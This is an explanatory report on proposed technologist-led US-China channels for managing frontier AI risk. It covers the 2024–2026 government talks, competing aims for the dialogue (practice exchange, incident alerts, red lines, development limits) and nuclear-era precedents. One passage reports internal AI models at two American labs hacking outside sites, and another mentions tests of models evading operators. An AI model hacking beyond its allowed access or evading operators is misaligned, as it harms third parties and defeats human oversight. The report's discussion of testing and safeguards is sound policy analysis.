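# Technologist-led risk management between the United States and China for frontier AI

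## Who builds frontier AI in the two countries, and how their governments talk about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays, a single frontier model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and look for security holes in a network, though nobody designed it for any one of those jobs. Much of the worry about frontier AI comes from that breadth. A model that finds security holes for people to fix can also find them for attackers, and a model that helps a biologist may help somebody who wants a weapon. The frontier moves quickly, and a model that led the field one year is often a cheap product the next.

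Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models. One idea for handling the dangers is a technologist-led channel, in which the two countries' engineers and researchers stay in regular contact and, instead of diplomats, set the agenda and do the work. Its supporters want it to produce risk-management tools, such as tests, thresholds and warning procedures, that people can use to find, measure, report or reduce risks.

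Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks involve only private individuals, such as professors, company staff and retired officials. Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and serving officials who attend unofficially, so that nothing they say commits their ministry. The track does not determine whether technologists lead the talks. For example, retired ambassadors could hold a Track 2 meeting on AI without any engineers present. If engineers from two government testing bodies ran the same test on the same model and compared results, they would be leading a Track 1 exchange.

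### The companies

On CNBC in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading American developers, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Google belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. Anthropic and OpenAI grew on money from outside investors, including Amazon and Google for Anthropic and Microsoft for OpenAI. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's board. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

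China has more frontier AI developers than the United States. Alibaba, an e-commerce group listed in New York and Hong Kong, makes the Qwen models. Liang Wenfeng started both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax began as venture-backed start-ups, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tencent, a games and messaging group, also have large AI divisions. State-linked funds have invested in some of these firms, including Zhipu, but none of the firms is part of a government ministry.

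Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The developer cannot recall the model once it is released, and a user with some skill can remove its safety training. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse or log customers' requests or cut off their access. Both countries have exceptions. ByteDance keeps its best models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published smaller open-weight ones.

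President Donald Trump told Fox News in May that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", and Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". Neither man gave a figure. In January 2026, Epoch AI, an American research group that combines the results of many tests into one scale, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate is now most of a year old, averages over almost three years, and covers only released models, so the current gap may be different. If the lag is still about seven months, an ability that only a few American companies have in the spring may be in a downloadable Chinese model around the turn of the year, available to anyone with enough hardware.

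Bessent's stated aim for talks with China is consistent with this. He told CNBC that the two governments would work out a protocol on best practices, to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". In November, after a trip to China, he guessed that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

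Because private companies build frontier AI, the two governments can agree in good faith to discuss its risks and still have little first-hand evidence to share. When a model does something dangerous or unexpected in training, the employees running the job see it first, and the logs are on the company's machines. Foreign ministries have no such employees or logs, and they do not speak for the companies. Officials also cannot take the companies' help for granted. In May, Bessent praised the American developers as good partners and added that "everything has been voluntary by the companies". Open weights help only a little. An American tester can download a Chinese model and probe it without asking anyone, but the download does not include a record of what went wrong during development.

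### Government talks from Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached near San Francisco the previous November. Geopolitechs describes the meeting as "setting up the table", which seems fair. The two sides issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement, and announced no projects or rules. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. They also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules for AI, which the Americans did not endorse. The delegations were mismatched too, with diplomats from the foreign ministry's North America department leading the Chinese side, and White House security staff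 and the State Department leading the American side.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite result that November in Lima, at their last meeting. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had formally put this in writing at the leader level. The short statement included no means of verification. It concerns each military's use of AI and places no requirements on the companies that build frontier models.

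Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva format. The two governments' dealings over AI were mostly about chip controls. This changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails", but he also said that it was hard to put up guardrails while competing, and that "it does not really work that way too much".

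Anthropic's Mythos model was probably part of the reason for the change of position. Bessent told CNBC that it had brought a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. Former American officials made a case for talks that had less to do with shared danger. They argued in July that safety talks would give Washington a view of China's advances and weak points, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That argument may win support for the dialogue in Washington, but it could also make Chinese engineers careful about what they say in the talks.

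### New York and Washington, September 2026

The dialogue began inside the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, and their teams discussed AI there. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, outside that mechanism. The people now running the AI talks are also negotiating tariffs, so AI comes before senior officials regularly, but developments in the trade dispute could affect the talks.

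Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts, which nearly match. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel through which each country can warn the other of a serious AI incident. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House put "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that neither text settled which events would count as incidents or what each side would have to report.

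The other difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text to AI. Trump disliked the word "artificial", which he said makes intelligence sound "fake", and wanted all US documents to use the new term. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported that Xi had agreed to it. If he did, Chinese officials have not adopted the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" throughout, and so did Guo when he took questions on the dialogue two days later.

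The White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, including the models people use today, whereas researchers use it for a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans at almost everything. So the "SI Dialogue" and the "AI Dialogue" are the same, and an "SI incident" does not require a superhuman machine.

When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking with the United States through it "and other channels", but that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva.

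### Shenzhen, and the round promised for November

The Chinese side, at least, had fairly specific expectations for November. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up concrete questions at the next round. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") lists three directions: a shared way of classifying and grading AI risks, procedures for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in wider exchanges that would let more countries be heard. Classification is the most basic of the three because, according to the commentary, the two sides have nothing to coordinate if they cannot agree on what counts as a major risk.

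Bessent described a similar agenda from the American side in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, which leaves open whether anyone else would meet. A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

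Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human.

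If Bessent's account is accurate, this extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military action of any kind. But Xinhua's report of the meeting says only that Xi called for human control in general terms, and it mentions no agreement about the military.

The November round probably did not take place as a separate meeting, or at least not in public. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention one. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the financial magazine Caixin still described the round as planned for that month, in a photo caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"). The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence because officials publicised other working meetings. China's Commerce Ministry, for example, announced that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts,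 had held its first session by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Yonhap suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might just be the Trump-Xi meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, but AI got only part of an hour that also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. Officials may instead have met privately, or the exchange may have been delayed. Neither side has published a scheme for classifying risks, a shared testing practice or rules for the incident channel.

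The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reported after the Shenzhen meeting that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, would probably be left for that summit. It did not list the AI dialogue among the unresolved issues.

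## Deciding what the channel is for

In September the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, but they did not say what the exchange should produce. Some of its supporters want specialists to compare safety methods and do nothing more. Others want a way to stop an AI accident from turning into a conflict between the two countries, and still others want both countries to hold back AI development itself. Anyone setting up a channel has to choose its aim early, because the aim determines who must attend and how much the companies must reveal.

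### Exchanging good practice without bargaining

The most modest aim is for each side to explain how it tests and safeguards its models, without requiring anything in return. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments' agencies. The experts would keep to a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models before release, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would not discuss export controls, China's open-weight policy or Chinese access to American models.

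MacCarthy and Schonander use the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their model for any understanding the channel produces. They say the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. Such an understanding needs no enforcement because neither side gives anything up. For the same reason, it changes little, so most of the channel's benefit has to come from what the two sides learn.

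Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that each government will act on AI's risks when it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks can still make both countries' systems safer, which matters because a catastrophe could cross borders. They can also show each government what the other is doing about safety. Sheehan thinks that without that information, leaders will assume the other side is neglecting safety to win.

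Some of the lessons would go from China to America. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, but Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how this system works, though he does not want the United States to copy the speech controls it serves.

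This aim would require fairly little of companies. They would lend experts and check what those experts may say, but would not have to change a product or delay a release. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that engineers could discuss how to organise a red team, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. He wants the US government to work closely with the developers on these limits, while remembering that they have interests of their own.

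### Crisis management and red lines

An AI accident can look like an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that a government could mistake an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system for deliberate hostility, and retaliate before it knows what happened. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and many Americans share her worry.

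One of them is the industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote. He thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments also define red lines. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by non-state actors. Triolo does not expect arms control. Settling the red lines in advance is attractive because officials in a crisis have little time to work out what the other side finds intolerable.

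There is some precedent for keeping such talks going. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

Governments find it harder to observe red lines than to keep meeting. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft intended to give their companies a commercial advantage. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A ban on using AI against hospital networks would be easier to apply, since an attack on a hospital is visible, but investigators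 would still have to establish that an AI system carried out the attack and who was directing the system.

Engineers would therefore have to specify what evidence shows that somebody has crossed a line. Companies would have to report accidents to their government quickly, including ones they would rather keep quiet. Somebody in each capital would need the authority to act on these reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has put one institution clearly in charge of judging frontier AI's risks.

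MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that Triolo's plan was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. The two governments have since moved partway toward it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed such a system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel, but they have not announced any red lines.

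### Limits on development

Supporters of mutual limits think better tests and faster warnings will not be enough if models keep improving faster than anyone learns to control them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that researchers working on control mainly lack time, and that competition between companies and between countries keeps reducing the time they have. The think tank wants the governments to discuss "pacing", a deliberate slowing of development that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for in an open letter.

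It listed five hoped-for results from the September talks: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, a working group that included scientists and companies, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a statement by the two presidents about loss of control. The emergency line now exists on paper, but on 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

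Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, also wants limits, but only after the United States extends its lead. MacCarthy and Schonander wrongly cite him as wanting this dialogue to negotiate them. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up. He would first tighten chip controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Chinese leaders who felt threatened by American AI would then have a reason to accept limits in return for modest ones on the United States. He thinks they would comply because the United States could use its superior AI to catch them cheating. It is less clear why an American government with a two-year lead would agree to limit itself.

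The most detailed scheme is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so this is the easy part.
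2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect.
4. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba go on training and selling models there, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, when models match the best human minds, the countries stop raising the ceiling for about ten years and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

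The companies would give up a good deal of secrecy. Centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and techniques for making models behave as intended, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, while centres that only serve customers would stay private. Money would be a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap the computation used in training and restrict dangerous research, though research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

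R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against signing any of this. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street fears a repeat because AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Plan A partly answers this by having inspectors count chips instead. But algorithms and chips improve, so a hidden stock becomes more useful every year. The AI Futures Project itself expects that the missing 1.5 percent could produce something dangerous after a little more than a decade.

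The biggest disagreement is about how China behaves when it is behind. The AI Futures Project thinks a country losing a race would welcome an enforced tie. McGuire thinks China will refuse limits until it gives up hope of winning. Kimmel expects Chinese officials to suspect a covert attempt to contain their country, and notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position. That nuclear record counts against Plan A, at least as something to propose now.

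### What Chinese experts would accept

Chinese scholars who write about the dialogue mostly want something between an exchange of methods and a set of red lines. They do not speak for their government. Xiao complained in early September that Beijing had not yet stated a clear public agenda, which left Americans to propose most of the topics. The three directions that Yuyuan Tantian later published began to fill that gap.

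Xiao wants talks on narrow subjects and in May called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She would start with misuse by non-state actors, where the two countries could name kinds of infrastructure that need protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For malfunctions of frontier models, she proposes a joint technical working group to meet regularly and discuss testing methods, release practices and incident reports. She also asks for safe places to meet, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without fearing that attending will make later travel harder.

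Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, would build on the Lima statement by extending it to Britain, France and Russia, bringing it into the United Nations, and turning its general principle into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so the two countries need to agree on which uses are unacceptable. To do that, their militaries would have to discuss systems they normally keep secret. Engineers from AI companies could advise on how models fail, but they could not take the militaries' place in those talks.

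Cai Cuihong of Fudan University treats reciprocity as the main condition. She is open to the two sides exchanging methods for evaluating models, red teaming and reporting incidents. But she writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also objects to officials using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange, and wants developing countries to help make the rules.

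Cai is more specific in an August interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She says the two countries could look for common ways to test whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or whether AI agents stray from human goals, without disclosing core technology or commercial secrets. Each country would keep its sensitive biological data within its borders. She also suggests basic limits on conduct, such as not using AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.

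Cai has reason to worry about who writes the rules. In May, Bessent said that the United States would build its own practices and values into AI models and spread them worldwide, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If American officials handed Chinese laboratories a finished test on those terms, it would probably fail Cai's condition, however good it was. A test that engineers from both countries designed together would have a better chance of meeting it.

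None of Xiao, Sun and Cai asks for a limit on how capable models may become. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that negotiators separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and that Washington first prove its rules work on American companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously dangerous capabilities. That leaves some room for limits on particular capabilities, but falls far short of allowing inspectors into data centres.

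### Would Beijing gain by stalling?

Critics in Washington suspect that China would use the talks to stall. Kimmel explains that, in their view, long negotiations preserve the status quo, which Beijing wants in some fields, and let a government look responsible while it delays binding rules. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) reports a similar charge, that Chinese officials will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The critics can cite the Chinese complaints in Geneva as evidence.

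Stalling helps a country only if the other side holds something back while it waits, and in an exchange without bargaining, neither side does. American companies keep building, Congress can keep tightening controls, and a Chinese delegation that says nothing useful has mostly wasted time. The new chip rules in November are consistent with this, since the dialogue had not won China a reprieve. Stalling would be a much more serious problem in talks about limits, because a country that slowed its own development while negotiators argued over definitions would lose ground to the other.

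The United States would also gain from listening, as the former officials in Chow's report argued. Singer adds that China now has more to contribute than it did in Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. So Chinese engineers could probably take a useful part in a technical exchange. Their government may still concede nothing, and Kimmel admits that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting.

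### Safety for chips

The other common fear is a trade in which Washington loosens chip controls and Beijing promises to do more on safety. Singer, Sheehan and McGuire all reject such a trade. Sheehan argues that making advanced AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that people who do it as a concession to a foreign government will do it half-heartedly. The trade would also be lopsided, because the United States could not recall the chips once they had arrived, while a Chinese laboratory could quietly stop testing.

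Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, where Cai is deputy director, describe chips as the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. By that test, American requests for cooperation on safety look insincere while the United States is cutting off China's access to chips. Xiao asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks.

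Keeping chips out does not rule out every bargain. Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Trump's liking for deals could produce AI safety agreements with verifiable commitments, probably checked by tracking the use of computing power. Each country would then trade one safety commitment for another. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave even that kind of exchange for later.

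So far the governments have kept chip controls and AI safety separate, but only barely. Stanciuc reports that the American alert proposal in September did not include chip controls, and the two sides still agreed on a channel. But the AI talks took place inside the trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry said it would handle follow-up work there too, according to Global Times. The same officials could therefore link chips and safety whenever they wanted. After November's chip rules, the promised AI round did not visibly take place. This may be a coincidence, but Xiao had warned of this sequence. A technical working group with its own calendar would be less exposed to this risk.

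### How an exchange can be useful without trust

A Chinese official's statement that his country takes some risk "very seriously" and is testing for it proves little, and Sheehan does not ask Americans to take such statements on trust. But a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Someone who has really tested whether a model can evade its operators can explain what the test missed and why the team changed it, which someone reading from a briefing paper usually cannot do. The Americans gain confidence in the other side's understanding, though not in its intentions. This is also a good argument for sending engineers, who know which follow-up questions to ask.

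Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk is not the same as acting on it. He would combine what the Americans learn with an analysis of China's interests, and treat the result as evidence about what China might do. The people who take part in the talks may also not be the ones who make the decisions. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that the Chinese officials best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or the wish to engage. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks and the ability to test models, while governments have the authority to make policy, bind companies and manage a crisis.

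Competition is the other difficulty, and the best example comes from the United States. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. They paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely restarted, although both companies said they favoured coordinated pacing. A Chinese engineer who had questioned their staff that month would have been convinced that the Americans understood the danger, but would have been wrong to infer that they would keep training paused. Sheehan's method can improve a government's guesses about its rival, which is enough for exchanging good practice. But a government that restrains itself because of a red line or a limit needs to be able to check what the other side does.

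### What engineers can start by themselves

Engineers can start exchanging good practice without waiting for a treaty or a summit. Within the law, they can compare published tests, agree on definitions and design a new test together. Xiao says that expert groups already discuss many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are political. MacCarthy and Schonander's version, which involves experts from government agencies, needs both governments' consent, but its results would reach people closer to power. Governments also have to be involved in discussions of unpublished findings about new threats.

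Crisis management needs governments from the start. Engineers can draft a severity scale or list the facts a first warning should contain, but they cannot promise that anyone will send or answer that warning. A red line that only engineers have agreed on does not restrain an army or an intelligence service. Limits on development need governments even more, since only a state can open its data centres to a rival's inspectors. But engineers could start work now on the monitoring equipment, which Astral Codex Ten estimates is one to two years from being ready.

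A technologist-led channel would sensibly start with exchange and make defining a serious incident one of its first joint tasks. The governments have agreed to warn each other but have not published what they would warn about, so they would have a use for the definition. The risk is that this approach is slow. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might prove insufficient, depending on where the technology goes. If the Center for American Progress is right about the pace, the two countries may need limits before their engineers have built the confidence to discuss them.

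## What earlier channels between scientists have produced

Scientists from rival countries have met since the 1950s to discuss dangerous technologies, at first mostly nuclear weapons and now also AI. Almost everyone who attends these meetings says they were worthwhile, but a harder test is whether anyone later used something the scientists made, such as an instrument, a measurement method or a reporting procedure. Joint statements can matter too, but they are easy to sign and their effects are hard to trace.

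### Pugwash and the black boxes

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to talk about nuclear weapons. They attended as private individuals, though the Soviet scientists needed their government's consent to travel. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares today's meetings of AI scientists with the Pugwash conferences.

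In September 1962, Pugwash came close to producing a tool for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the ban but had got stuck on underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and the Soviets feared that the inspectors would be spies. At a conference in London, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", which each country would accept on its soil. By December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told President Kennedy that he would accept three.

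The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, so they did not need the boxes. The idea for the boxes had taken only three months to get from private scientists to the top of the Soviet government, but nobody used it.

### What the weapons laboratories built

Contacts between engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratories produced more. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States had never ratified it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions well enough to catch cheating. In 1988 the two governments let their weapons scientists test whether they could. Each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground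 near the bomb and could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the spreading shock wave crushed the cable.

The two countries wrote this method into a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as technical work that helped rivals reach arms control agreements. It is probably the best result any of these channels achieved, but it had unusual advantages, because both governments already had a treaty they wanted to save and knew exactly which number to measure.

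Some of the same people worked together again after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had inherited large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and in places protected them with weak locks and paper ledgers. From 1994, engineers from American laboratories and Russian institutes installed radiation detectors at gates, cameras in storage rooms and computerised inventories. The work went on for about twenty years, until the two countries fell out over Ukraine in 2014 and Russia refused most further help.

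### The exchange with China and the Cox Report

American contact with China's bomb designers owed a lot to an old friendship. Ray Nix of the Los Alamos laboratory and Yang Fujia of Fudan University had been young researchers together in Copenhagen in 1964. In 1979 Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, had dinner at a Washington reception with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang later invited Agnew to China, and Agnew insisted on seeing the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels and took home rock for Los Alamos to analyse, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). His former colleagues wanted the rock because the ground affects how distant seismometers register an explosion.

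A formal programme followed in the 1990s. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts in July 1994. The programme linked the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. China had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992 and needed people who understood how to verify such agreements. Nancy Hayden, who took part for Sandia, told the Pulitzer Center that the academy's sheltered scientists "suddenly found themselves thrust into roles they had no idea how to fulfill".

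Most of the practical work concerned fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. China tracked this material much as the Soviet Union had, and American experts feared that its system could fail in the same way during a political crisis. In 1998, at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a modern system for guarding, measuring and counting such material.

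In return, the Americans visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, and what they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time and led the exchange, credits wider nuclear cooperation with helping China build a modern regulatory system and improve its security practices.

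In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets and cited the exchange as part of its case. The Cox Report, part of which the USC US-China Institute has put online, alleged that the academy's managers had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that the presence of Chinese scientists there made it easier to target American weapons designers.

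Marco Di Capua of Livermore replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua 1999) that the programme had had "elaborate controls" on what people could discuss from the beginning, and that suspending it was a setback just as the benefits were starting to appear. Hecker also thinks the usual story of "grand theft" underestimates China's ability to invent things for itself. Both men had worked for the laboratories and had reason to defend them. The committee described how the visits could have helped Chinese spies, which is easier than showing that a particular visit gave away a secret.

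The exchange ended anyway, and in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the two countries to restart it with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Cooperation continued under a separate agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology, reviewed in Pregenzer's *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011). The two countries later opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing.

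This history is a discouraging precedent for an AI channel, because the engineers had official backing, written controls and a working demonstration and still lost the programme to a political scandal. Di Capua could at least cite the controls when the accusations came. An AI company whose staff had talked to Chinese engineers without such controls would have a much weaker defence.

### Why rivals share some safety technology and keep the rest

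In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies when nuclear powers help each other control their weapons. One technology he considers is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A country might want its enemy to have such locks, since an unauthorised launch would be a disaster for both.

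Ding compares American decisions about helping four countries secure their nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it gave Russia extensive help with nuclear safety and security, but refused when Chinese officials sought lock technology. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its arsenal, but did not share the lock technology.

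Scholars usually explain such choices by politics. A government may fear that sharing will reveal its own weak points or make a rival bolder. Ding adds that the complexity of the technology also matters. The first locks were so simple that a description of the idea gave the Soviets most of the help they needed. Later systems were built into the design of the weapon, and engineers could not explain them fully on paper. They would have had to pass on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice, which required knowing and trusting the engineers on the other side. The article, as quoted in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, calls sustained technical cooperation "crucial to building the trust". American and Russian weapons scientists had built up that trust since 1988, but American and Chinese scientists had barely started to.

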